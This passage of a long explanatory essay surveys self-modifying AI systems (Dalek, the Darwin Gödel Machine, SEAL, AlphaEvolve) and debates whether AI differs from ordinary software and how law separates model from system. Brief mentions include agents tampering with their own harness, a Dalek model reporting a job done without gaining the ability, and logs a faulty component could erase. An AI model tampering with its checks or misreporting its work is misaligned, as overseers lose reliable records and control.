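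The second premise also doesn't specify how much of a change may come from outside. A user who marks a message as spam supplies one bit of information, and the filter calculates the new probability. A developer who types 0.685 into a settings screen supplies the entire result, even if the filter's own code saves it. Most people would call only the first case self-modification, but there are many cases in between. Koch concedes that the boundary between inside and outside is porous for systems that interact closely with their surroundings.

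### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

*Dalek* (Xie, September 2026) tries to build the agent's boundary into the system so that nobody has to choose it afterwards. According to Xie, an agent can write a new tool and use it at once, but whether the tool survives a restart or is included in a copy of the agent usually depends on the file system, a deployment script or an operator. The same code could therefore be a change to the agent or just a file it produced.

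Xie's design builds on a scheme for a self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann presented in 1948. In Xie's notation, the machine is:

E = (A + B + C + D) + G

A is a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it. B copies descriptions without interpreting them. C controls the order of the steps. D is any other machinery the machine carries, which plays no part in reproduction. G is a description of A, B, C and D.

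When E reproduces, C first has A build a new A + B + C + D from G. C then has B copy G, puts the copy into the new machine and starts it. The result is another complete E. G only has to stay unchanged while B copies it. It doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on forever.

### How Dalek draws its boundary

In Dalek, G is text that includes the source code of the machine's components. D consists of a language model, which writes new components, and a program that tests them. If a component passes, the model has the constructor install it, and a registry adds it to G. From then on, the component persists across restarts and appears in every copy.

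Xie sets four obligations for machines of this kind:

- Host boundary: every mechanism that affects a claim about the machine is either part of the machine or on a list of things the host computer provides.
- Construction language: a finite set of parts and rules for combining them determines what a legal machine is and when a new component belongs to it.
- Admissible transitions: the design specifies which changes are possible, and each of them turns a legal machine into another legal machine.
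- Rule heredity: the rules for building a successor are in the description, so the successor inherits them and can inherit revised ones.

The host contract, Ω, lists the only three things the host provides: running programs, storing data, and sending and receiving messages. In the experiments, a Linux computer with Python 3 fulfilled it. Even the runtime, the software that delivers messages between components, is part of G and is included in each copy.

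Dalek also keeps a permanent record of its messages and changes, called the ledger (H). Xie defines an individual machine as the pair (G, H). A copy inherits G but starts with an empty ledger, so two machines with identical code are still different individuals.

### What the Dalek experiments show

In the first experiment, Xie asked a Dalek to write "hello" into a file and read it back. The machine had no component for handling files, so its model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, wrote one. The first two versions failed the test. The third passed and was installed, and the model used it to finish the job. The whole process took about ninety seconds. A copy of the machine had the same component, byte for byte, but not the "hello" file, because that was on the host and not in G.

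An earlier attempt shows why Xie separates installing a component from running code. The model wrote the file while testing a single-use component, installed the component without calling it, and reported that it was done. The file existed, but the machine had gained no useful ability. Xie changed only the model's instructions before the successful run.

In another experiment, Xie removed C, and the machine could no longer reproduce. The model received a specification of what C had to do, but not the old code, and wrote a 2,112-character replacement. The machine then produced a copy, which used the same replacement to produce a third generation.

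Another experiment changed the runtime to show that a machine can pass on new basic rules. The parent's ledger did not change, but every row in the ledgers of its child and grandchild carried a new mark. Xie wrote the change, and no language model took part. In Koch's terms, the change reached the structural level, but its content came from outside.

People also supplied the tasks, specifications and diagnoses in the other experiments. The language model is only partly inside the boundary. G contains the prompt and the code for contacting the model, but the model's weights stay on a remote server, so a copied Dalek contacts the same service as its parent. Xie acknowledges that new ideas come from outside the machine and that "self" here does not imply independent intentions.

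The experiments are good evidence that such a machine can exist, since components did pass through the defined steps into later generations. They provide little evidence of how reliably this works, because Dalek is one author's system and Xie ran each experiment with a live model only once. Xie also argues that every permitted change leaves the machine legal, but a legal machine may have lost the ability to repair or copy itself.

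The evidence consists of Dalek's own ledgers, which Xie published with the paper. They record what passes between components, but not what a component does directly to the host's files or over the network. The ledgers are also files on the host, so a badly written component could presumably damage them without leaving a record.

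## How AI systems change their own instructions, code and weights

Most AI systems that change themselves, like Dalek, rewrite the text and code around a language model and leave its weights unchanged. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness with its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Each update produces a new pair from the earlier ones and some information about them, such as test results. Usually only Σ changes, and often only a small part of it.

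### Notes and memory files

The smallest lasting change an agent can make is to save a note. After the payroll repair, the agent might write "Overtime starts after 40 hours" in its memory file, which survives a restart. Nobody has to see the note before the agent saves it, unless the harness requires approval for every edit, though anyone with access can delete it later. A copy of the agent on another engineer's laptop won't have the note unless somebody copies the file or keeps it in a shared folder.

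Some notes only add information, such as the date the Canadian office closes. But a note like "Always run the tests before editing" affects every later repair, so it is a rule in Koch's sense.

If an agent does better after writing itself a rule, that isn't good evidence that the rule is right. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study of rule files (standing instructions for coding agents), which found that random files helped about as much as carefully chosen ones. A fair test would also need a comparison group of agents given an unrelated rule.

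### Skills and tools that agents write

A skill is a document, sometimes with scripts, that explains how to do a type of task. The agent finds it by its name and a one-line description, and loads the rest only when a task seems to need it. After adding payslips for three countries, the payroll agent could save a skill called "add-country", with the steps in order and a script that searches for stray dollar signs. Agents can also write tools. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), Live-SWE-agent starts with only a command shell and writes more tools as it works on a task.

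Skills and tools are files, so they last as long as the place where the agent saves them. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), the agent has instructions to save every skill twice, once in its harness's skills folder and once in a log folder for the researchers. The skills folder is inside a container, so a skill saved only there would disappear with it. A new copy of the agent gets the skill only if somebody installs the file. No person approves the skills. The agent drafts each one, designs the tests, grades the results and repeats this at least three times.

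The evidence on whether agents write useful skills is mixed. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents running in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI wrote skills for a task and then tried to solve it with them. Compared with having no skills, curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, but the agents' own skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Claude Code's scores fell even though it had a higher effort setting when it wrote its own skills than when it had none.

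This was a hard test because the agents wrote each skill before they had any experience with the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026) used a similar design for investment problems and gave the agent 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem. Self-written skills usually didn't improve the result. *FinSkillBench* attributes this to the extra work and the untested instructions. It suggests that skills might be useful if an agent kept and corrected them over many tasks, but it didn't test this.

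*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a better result for an agent that also evaluates and manages its skills. Using skills it had written, the agent scored 85.2%, while Codex scored 75.8% and Claude Code 75.5% with theirs. But each score covers only the tasks for which that agent had produced skills (44 for Claude Code and 47 for each of the other two), so the agents may not have faced the same tasks. One of the most successful skills contains the equations for a feedback controller and the exact file format that the grading program requires. That format may be of little use on a job with a different grader.

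Repeated editing can also undo earlier gains. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* cites a small experiment in which a model revised its skills over four rounds, using records of the agent's runs. Accuracy rose and then fell. Even so, Hermes Agent by default edits its skills without testing the changes.

In all of these experiments, the model and the tests stayed fixed. The agents changed a folder of files, and deleting the folder would bring back the original agent.

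### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help, but in practice nobody can prove that a new tool will help a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, has one of them write a modified copy of its own harness, and measures how many programming tasks the copy solves.

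The archive began with one simple agent. Its model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its only tools were a shell and an editor that could view or overwrite whole files. The main experiment used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, and produced 80 new agents. Each one took four steps:

1. A fixed formula picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
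2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.

The formula gives each agent a weight, where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working offspring:

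weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no offspring and 0.1 with four. The starting agent solved 20%, which gives it a weight of 0.047 before it has offspring, but it always remains eligible. Keeping low-scoring agents eligible mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

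The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one of its features. Polyglot, a second benchmark, contains programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

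The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. In that version, the starting agent edited all the others and never changed, so none of the edits came from an improved agent. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The other 11 points may have come from agents getting better at changing agents, but the two versions didn't cost the same. A full run took about two weeks and $22,000, while the version with the unchanging editor cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%.

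The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the system picks the best of many agents using the same tasks that produce the reported result. The Polyglot figures in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on that sample but 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

The agents' changes were fairly ordinary engineering. Some let the editor view particular lines and replace particular pieces of text. Others had the agent try a task several times and use another model call to pick the best attempt. Many changes failed, leaving only 51.3% of the new agents still able to edit code.

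Because o1's input included the official tests for each failed task, it could have suggested code that works only on those tasks. The researchers checked the logs and the agents' code and found no sign of this. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%, a gain that memorized answers couldn't explain.

The harnesses helped other models unevenly. The SWE-bench harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the harness that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one point to the score of each of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, although a one-point gain is hard to distinguish from no gain.

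Each new harness is a complete folder of code, so it survives a restart and can be copied in full. The researchers monitored the agents and isolated them from the rest of the computer, but a test score, not a person, determined which changes were kept. The models, the benchmark and the rule for picking parents were fixed. Each agent in the archive writes a modified copy and stays unchanged itself, so "self-modification" describes the archive as a whole better than any single agent in it.

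### Successors in 2026

Later researchers made some of the fixed parts changeable. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that better coding agents are also better at improving themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), relies less on this assumption. It evaluates an agent partly by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A mediocre coder can therefore count as a good parent if its descendants do well.

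Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, but still doesn't change the weights. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the editable procedure brought gains in several domains.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the agent may rewrite all the source code that runs it, including the system prompt and the tools, as well as its notes on earlier changes. The model and an execution interface stay fixed. The interface calls the model, runs commands and records the whole run. Dalek's ledgers were ordinary files that a bad component could damage. Here, a bad change to the harness shouldn't be able to stop the recording, provided the agent really can't edit the interface.

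*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes an attempt to guide each update without benchmark scores. Since the harness is a folder of source code, someone can inspect a change before any test. According to the paper, inspection can't establish whether the new version performs better. Skipping benchmark tests would save money, though, as testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350.

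Research on AI systems that modify themselves is growing quickly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites at least six such systems from July to October 2026, including a "Mendel Gödel Machine". It also cites an audit of self-improving agents that tamper with their harness.

### Models that write their own training material

An agent can edit its harness because the harness is text. A model can change its weights indirectly, by writing text that a training program then uses to adjust them. The weights are billions of numbers, and no current model works out new values for them one by one.

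Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that does this. Suppose the model reads that overtime will start after 38 hours next year. It might write that a 40-hour week will then include two hours of overtime. Zweiger and colleagues call such text a self-edit (SE). The training program adjusts the weights to make the text more likely:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

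SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is further training on example texts, and θ′ is the new set of weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without having it in context.

An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the training program made a separate updated model from each. The self-edit whose model did best on the questions became a training example for the original model. The loop then discarded the updated models and started a second round. This stage makes the model better at writing study material, but most of the facts in the passages disappear with the discarded models.

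The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and passages from the SQuAD reading test. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
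| Passage and text by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. With one passage, adding text the model wrote itself raised the score by about six points, and training the model to write better text raised it by another seven. SEAL's text beat GPT-4.1's by less than one point with one passage, but by 4.4 points with 200.

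A second experiment used visual puzzles and an even smaller model. For each self-edit, the model chose from a menu of training settings, such as whether to add rotated versions of the examples and how fast to change the weights. It made five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 led to a correct answer. Without the outer loop, eight did. The model solved every puzzle with settings designed by people, but the researchers had selected puzzles that could be solved with such settings.

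Updates to the weights can interfere with one another. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, whereas adding a line to a memory file doesn't change the other lines. Updates are also slow to evaluate. Each self-edit needs its own training run and test, which together take 30 to 45 seconds, so evaluating the 500 in the SQuAD experiment one at a time would take four to six hours.

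SEAL changed the model's weights, but people chose the training method, the prompt asking for self-edits ("List several implications derived from the content") and the exam questions in advance. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the harness. In SEAL and in that paper's own experiments, a self-edit can contain only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies. *SIA* (2026) changes both the harness and the weights, improving the harness first and updating the weights once the harness stops getting better.

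New weights survive a restart once somebody saves them, and every copy of the model that loads them has the change. The payroll agent can't change its own model's weights, because the model is on the provider's servers. The provider would have to approve and install any update, and any other customers using the same model would get the new weights too.

### AlphaEvolve and the software that trains models

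Training depends on ordinary software, which a model can improve without changing its own weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to improve programs. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, code that scores other versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system draws earlier programs from a database, has a model propose changes and scores the results. Only the best correct programs go back into the database.

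Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a specialized program that multiplies matrices on Google's AI chips during Gemini's training. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected from actual use. The other half were reserved for testing the best rule it found.

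The paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with several months for engineers. These percentages suggest that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time. The new rule doesn't change the kernel's mathematics, so the next Gemini would finish training sooner but wouldn't be more capable unless Google used the saved time for more training.

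Google DeepMind (2025) said the rule made training AlphaEvolve's own underlying models more efficient. That is true of the Gemini series, but the models that wrote the rule had already finished training. The rule lasts because Google put it into its training software. The Gemini weights don't contain it, so someone who had only the weights couldn't use it to train the next model faster.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to modifying itself through a lesser-known feature that improves the instructions it gives its own models, although the evaluator stays fixed. Results on one matrix problem were worse when the researchers turned this feature off.

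Writing a good evaluator can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it toward valid solutions. Writing evaluators may become a common job, since AlphaEvolve is now generally available to Google's cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, an engineer at the company.

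### When models write code for the next model

Writing a rule for tile sizes is a very small part of developing a new model, and Google DeepMind now uses its models for other parts too. In November 2026 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. This definition is much weaker than Yampolskiy's, which requires software to get better at improving itself.

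In the weaker sense, a model can save engineers a lot of time while they still direct every change. So Kavukcuoglu's remark, an opinion about the causes of the lab's progress, doesn't show how much the models do on their own.

Counting the code changes that a model made alone would only roughly measure the model's contribution. An engineer takes part in a change whether they type a one-sentence request or rewrite half the code, and a simple count gives a change to a comment the same weight as a new training method.

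If the system boundary contains only a Gemini model, none of this is self-modification, because the model's weights stay the same while it writes code, and its successor has different weights. Adding the training software still leaves out the scientists whom the models assist. The smallest system that modifies itself here is therefore the company together with its models.

Google was already a self-modifying system in that sense when people typed every line of its code. Models now do more of that work. Even if they eventually made every code change alone, the smallest boundary would still include people as long as people chose the goals and decided when to train a new model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a small example, agents rewrote their own code for two weeks without human help, but people had chosen the benchmark that determined which changes counted as improvements.

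## Whether AI differs from ordinary software in kind or in degree

Ordinary programs were using other programs, starting processes and rewriting code long before AI agents did. Someone could still argue that agents are a different kind of thing, because nobody can say in advance what an agent will consist of. The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody can list the parts of an ordinary program before it runs.
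2. Nobody can list the parts of an AI agent before it runs.
3. The AI itself causes this difference, not the permissions or tools that people gave it.

"Parts" here means all the software involved in a job. If the premises are true, AI agents differ from ordinary software in kind, because every agent has a property that no ordinary program has. They differ only in degree if they just have more of something that ordinary programs also have.

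### Ordinary programs without a complete list

The payroll program fits the argument fairly well, apart from the tax service, but a web browser doesn't. When the payroll clerk opens a news site, the browser downloads the page along with its scripts, small programs that run inside the browser and can load more scripts from other companies' servers. An advertising exchange may hold an auction while the page loads and send a script from the winner. The browser's developers can't have listed these scripts in advance, and even the site's publisher may not know which advertiser will win.

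One could reasonably count only the code that a browser's developers shipped as part of the browser, and treat web pages as its input. By the same rule, the programs that a coding agent runs are not part of the agent, so the list of the agent's parts is complete too.

A package manager, a program that installs other programs, is another counterexample. When an engineer requests one package, the package manager looks up which other packages it needs, then which ones those need, and picks versions that work together. If somebody publishes a new version on Wednesday, the same command can install different code on Thursday than it did on Tuesday. Many package managers can save their choices in a lock file so that the next installation uses the same versions. This file is a complete list, but it exists only after the package manager has made its choices once.

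Only some ordinary programs have parts that can be listed, and the exceptions include some of the most widely used programs.

### AI systems with a complete list

Suppose the company downloads an open model with seven billion weights and runs it on a computer with no network connection. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. The only other parts are a file for converting text into tokens and the software that does the calculation. The model has no tools, and its weights are frozen because nobody trains it further. Its answers may vary because of the random draw, but they always come from the same parts. An engineer can confirm that two copies of the weights file are identical by comparing their checksums, which are short codes calculated from every byte of the file.

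This chatbot's boundaries are easier to define than those of the payroll program, which uses an outside tax service, but a complete list of the chatbot's parts doesn't explain how they work.

A defender of the argument could exclude a chatbot without tools because it isn't an agent. But an agent whose only tools are a calculator, a holiday lookup and a text search also has a complete list of the programs it can use, as long as none of these tools can start other programs. The model still chooses the order of the calls, so a task with ten calls has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, all limited to those three tools.

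### What makes a list open-ended

The coding agent's list is open-ended because it has a shell. If the engineer removes the shell and leaves only those three tools, the list is complete again, even though the model is the same. Letting the clerk type formulas made the payroll program's list open-ended without any AI. Any software with an interpreter therefore has an open-ended list, and whether to provide an interpreter is a decision about tools and permissions.

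However, an interpreter does nothing new until it receives new text. In the payroll program the text comes from the clerk, in the browser from web developers, and in the coding agent from the model.

This suggests a better argument for a difference in kind, which is that ordinary software can't work out which unforeseen program a task needs, or write it. When the payroll program runs `hours * 2`, the clerk has already chosen that formula. The package manager only picks the version of a package that an engineer chose. If the engineer tells a coding agent only that the Canadian payslips look wrong, it might write a script that nobody had planned for, use it to compare 200 payslips with the tax tables, and then delete it.

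AI does differ from ordinary software here, but ordinary software can also produce some programs that no person wrote. A database query specifies which records the user wants but not how to find them. The database estimates how much work several methods would take and picks one, and the resulting sequence of steps amounts to a small program. Excel's Flash Fill, introduced in 2013, can write short programs from examples. If a user types "Lovelace, A." next to "Ada Lovelace", it searches for text operations that produce this result and applies them to the rest of the column.

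*Beyond Turing Machines* (Ammon, 2009) describes an older program, SHUNYATA, that analyzed proofs of simple theorems and generated programs that could prove others. One result was a proof of a theorem called SAM's Lemma that was simpler than any known before.

These programs all work in a narrow field, with building blocks that a programmer chose. A language model can write a program for almost any task someone can describe. This difference in range is enormous, but it is a difference of degree, and it doesn't separate all AI from all ordinary software.

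Being able to write programs isn't enough to make the list open-ended, either. The frozen chatbot can also write the payslip script, but the script stays on the screen as text unless somebody runs it. An open-ended list requires both an interpreter and a source of new programs to run on it.

### Wegner's claim about interaction

Computer scientists debated a related question in the 1990s. In 1997 Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, claimed that systems that interact with the world while they run are more powerful than algorithms.

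The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there and moves the tape by one square. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following fixed rules.

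Wegner objected that a classical Turing machine gets all its input before it starts. But a car driving home has to respond to traffic that can't be known in advance. Systems that take input as they run, which he called interaction machines, can also use the abilities of the people or programs they interact with. In his example, a person who knows nothing about chess plays two masters at once and can win half the games by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. Similarly, a harness can't fix a bug, but it can pass text between an engineer and a model that can fix it.

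Wegner also argued, more formally, that nobody can describe an interaction machine's behavior completely. The machine's input can go on forever, and no list, even an endless one, can include every infinite sequence of symbols.

### The objections to Wegner

Prasse and Rittgen (1998) argued in *Why Church's thesis still holds* that interaction does not undermine the thesis. Ammon quotes their conclusion that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine can compute.

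*Are there new models of computation* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007) supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose people teach a computer by typing to it for years, and a device records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's life, someone feeds the tape into an identical second computer, which goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, even though all its input was on the tape before it started.

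They give a similar argument for the persistent Turing machine, a later model of interaction that keeps its memory between tasks. An ordinary Turing machine stops when it finishes a task. If its designer replaces each instruction to stop with one to return to the start, without erasing the working tape, the machine reads the next input and still has its earlier results. The persistent machine is therefore an ordinary Turing machine that never stops.

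The recording argument also works for a coding agent. With a log of the engineer's messages, the model's outputs and the results of every command, a second harness could repeat the payroll repair step by step. But the log didn't exist when the repair began. Cockshott and Michaelson show that interaction doesn't let a computer compute more functions, but not that anybody could have known beforehand what the computer would do.

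They concede something close to this. Their example is a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits (64 kilobytes). They measure the information in data by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Without outside input, everything the computer ever writes or outputs contains at most 2¹⁹ + 1 bits of information, however big the disk is. Input from a keyboard or a network removes this limit, and to that extent they grant that Wegner's distinction has "some practical validity".

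Other critics thought Wegner's point was true but uninteresting. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson imagines somebody who spends a decade announcing that Turing machines can't toast bread, though nobody had said they could without a toaster attached. In the same way, a Turing machine needs communication devices to communicate. *Computation Beyond Turing Machines* (2003), a blog reply to Wegner and his colleague Dina Goldin, agrees that they have a good point about human-computer interaction, but adds that Turing machines can simulate all the new models.

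Part of the disagreement is about what "more powerful" means. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, point out that a more powerful model could compute more functions or describe more of what computers do. The objections are convincing against the claim about functions but less convincing against the claim about description. Even some of Aaronson's commenters who accept the Church–Turing thesis find Turing machines awkward for studying interaction.

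### Two attempts to defend the claim

Ammon tries to prove Wegner right. Suppose a Turing machine could produce a list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on of every computable function that turns each whole number into a whole number. We can then define a new function:

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

If the list starts with f₁(n) = n, f₂(n) = 2n and f₃(n) = n², then g(1) = 2, g(2) = 5 and g(3) = 10. The new function g differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, from f₃ at 3, and so on. It is computable but not on the list, so no machine can produce a complete list.

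The proof is sound, and it resembles adding `+ 1` to the longest payroll formula. Ammon then argues that a system that can apply this reasoning to any machine it encounters can go beyond any machine specified in advance. That doesn't follow so easily, because building g from a given list is a mechanical step, which Ammon agrees a Turing machine can do. The system is unpredictable because nobody knows which list it will encounter, and that information comes from its surroundings.

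van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, are more explicit about where the extra power comes from. They note that people upgrade an ordinary personal computer throughout its life, so its program is "no longer fixed". In their model, the person who installs the upgrades belongs to the computer's environment. A function γ(t) gives the upgrade at time t, and there need not be any way to compute it. Upgrades may depend on the time but not on the current input, because otherwise the person could slip in ready-made answers. Their upgraded machines are more powerful than ordinary Turing machines, but only because of what comes in from outside.

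A coding agent that installs its own programs doesn't fit this account, since it may write a script in response to an error message it has just received. If the system's boundary includes the language model, the script is a product of the system's own computation and adds no power to it. Otherwise, the script is more outside input.

Wegner's distinction depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, makes this objection. If two programs exchange messages and we model both, we have an ordinary algorithm with two parts, but if we model one and treat the other as its environment, we have an interaction machine. The notes still describe it as worthwhile to study systems whose surroundings prevent people from modelling them fully.

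A system is open if information that arrives while it runs helps determine which programs take part, so that nobody can list them all from its code alone. The coding agent with a shell and the browser are open in this sense, while the frozen chatbot is closed.

### The argument from training

Another argument for a difference in kind is about how people make AI systems and has little to do with boundaries. David Manheim argued in a forum post that AI isn't software, but a few weeks later, in *Technologies and Terminology*, he conceded that he had misstated the case. The reply he liked best, from a commenter called gjm, was that AI is software "in something like the same way a human being is chemistry." It is true that a human being is chemistry, but a doctor who thought only about chemistry would miss most of what matters about a patient.

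An engineer can correct the payroll program's 48 by hand, but can't fix a model that makes the same mistake by finding a 48 among its weights. Developers have to train the model further or change the text it receives. Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026) mention in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* that Claude Code's harness includes plain English instructions such as "report outcomes faithfully". The work also requires different skills, and Manheim notes that some people who write prompts for language models can't write code.

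Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, contributed an analogy. A hardware enthusiast could correctly insist that software is only a pattern of physical states in a machine, but someone who thought only in those terms would never have predicted that programming would become a profession. Manheim's test for a new category is whether the old concepts stop working. A huge, convoluted spreadsheet is hard to fix but needs no new concepts, whereas programming needed ideas that circuit design didn't have. He thinks deep learning is as big a change as programming was, and he suggests the name "deepware".

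One commenter pointed out that faults in electronics and low-level software can seem inscrutable too. Manheim answered that nobody understands the huge lists of numbers in a model, and that people can only program the process that grows them. Someone replied that nobody understands large conventional systems either. A small bug can take weeks and several specialists to find, so engineers measure how often the system fails instead of working it out from the design. This commenter thought the same methods would work for AI with little change, except that several AI systems might coordinate to fail at once.

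Manheim's point about the numbers holds for very large models, but training isn't unique to them. Paul Graham's spam filter also got its numbers from examples, yet anyone can look up its probability for the word "free" and understand it, which nobody can do with one weight among billions. So there are cases between ordinary software and very large models. The chess program Stockfish added a neural network in version 12 and dropped its hand-written evaluation of positions in version 16. It would be odd to say that either change stopped it from being software.

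Sheldrake and Scheffler call traditional source code Software 1.0, neural networks Software 2.0, and language models with prompts and harnesses Software 3.0 to 3.2. This numbering reflects the change in how people make software without putting AI in a separate category.

Manheim's argument is stronger than the argument from listable parts, because every large model has weights that nobody can read, whether or not it has tools. But his argument supports a different conclusion, since the frozen chatbot is as much "deepware" as the coding agent even though its parts are easy to list.

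### Six systems compared

The table compares six systems by whether they bring other programs into a task, start new processes or copies, and make lasting changes to how they work. The payroll program is the basic version, without plug-ins or typed formulas, and the worm is the Morris worm of 1988.

| System | Brings in other programs | Starts processes or copies | Changes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
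| Payroll program | No, its code names the ones it uses | No | No |
| Browser | Yes, scripts from any page the user opens | Yes, often one for each site | Only by installing its developers' updates |
| Worm | Only the kinds its code names | Yes, copies on other machines | No |
| Just-in-time compiler | No | Usually not | No, it rewrites the program it runs, and only until the process ends |
| Frozen chatbot | No | No | No |
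| Coding agent with a shell | Yes, any that its permissions allow | Yes, processes and sometimes subagents | Yes, its notes and instructions, and its harness if permissions allow |

The frozen chatbot matches the payroll program on all three properties, so none of them separates AI from ordinary software. The browser comes closest to the coding agent, but people wrote the scripts it runs and the updates it installs. The agent can write its own, for tasks its developers never considered. A user can take away most of that ability by removing the agent's access to the shell.

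## Where standards and law draw the line between model and system

Removing an agent's shell changes the system but not the model, and different companies may be legally responsible for each. The EU's AI Act sets different duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models and companies that supply AI systems. A startup that puts its own harness around another company's model supplies a system. If it also trains that model a little further on its customers' records, it might become a model supplier too.

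### Where the definitions come from

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for definitions of both terms in 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Counting some repeats, they found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model.

Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD borrowed its framework from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. A kitchen robot might use a model to predict that the food in a closed fridge is going off, and another part of the robot would then decide what to do about it. The OECD kept this meaning in 2019, when it called a model an "actionable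 representation" of a system's environment.

A language model doesn't fit that description, because in a coding agent it chooses the actions itself. The OECD's later documents broadened the term to cover such cases. Its 2022 framework merged the model with the part of the system that turns inputs into outputs. A 2024 memorandum describes a model in five ways, including as a representation, a core component of a system and any function from inputs to outputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the revisions made the line between model and system less clear.

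Under the OECD's 2019 definition, an AI system consists of sensors, actuators (the parts that act on the world) and the logic connecting them. A person can serve as a sensor or an actuator, so a credit-scoring program and the bank employee who approves the loan could together make up one AI system.

The international standards body ISO, the US agency NIST and the EU all drew on the OECD's work. The OECD in turn revised its definition in 2024 with the EU's draft law in mind. So the similar wording in their documents doesn't mean that they reached the same answer independently.

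### Trained parameters and everything else

Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition for today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

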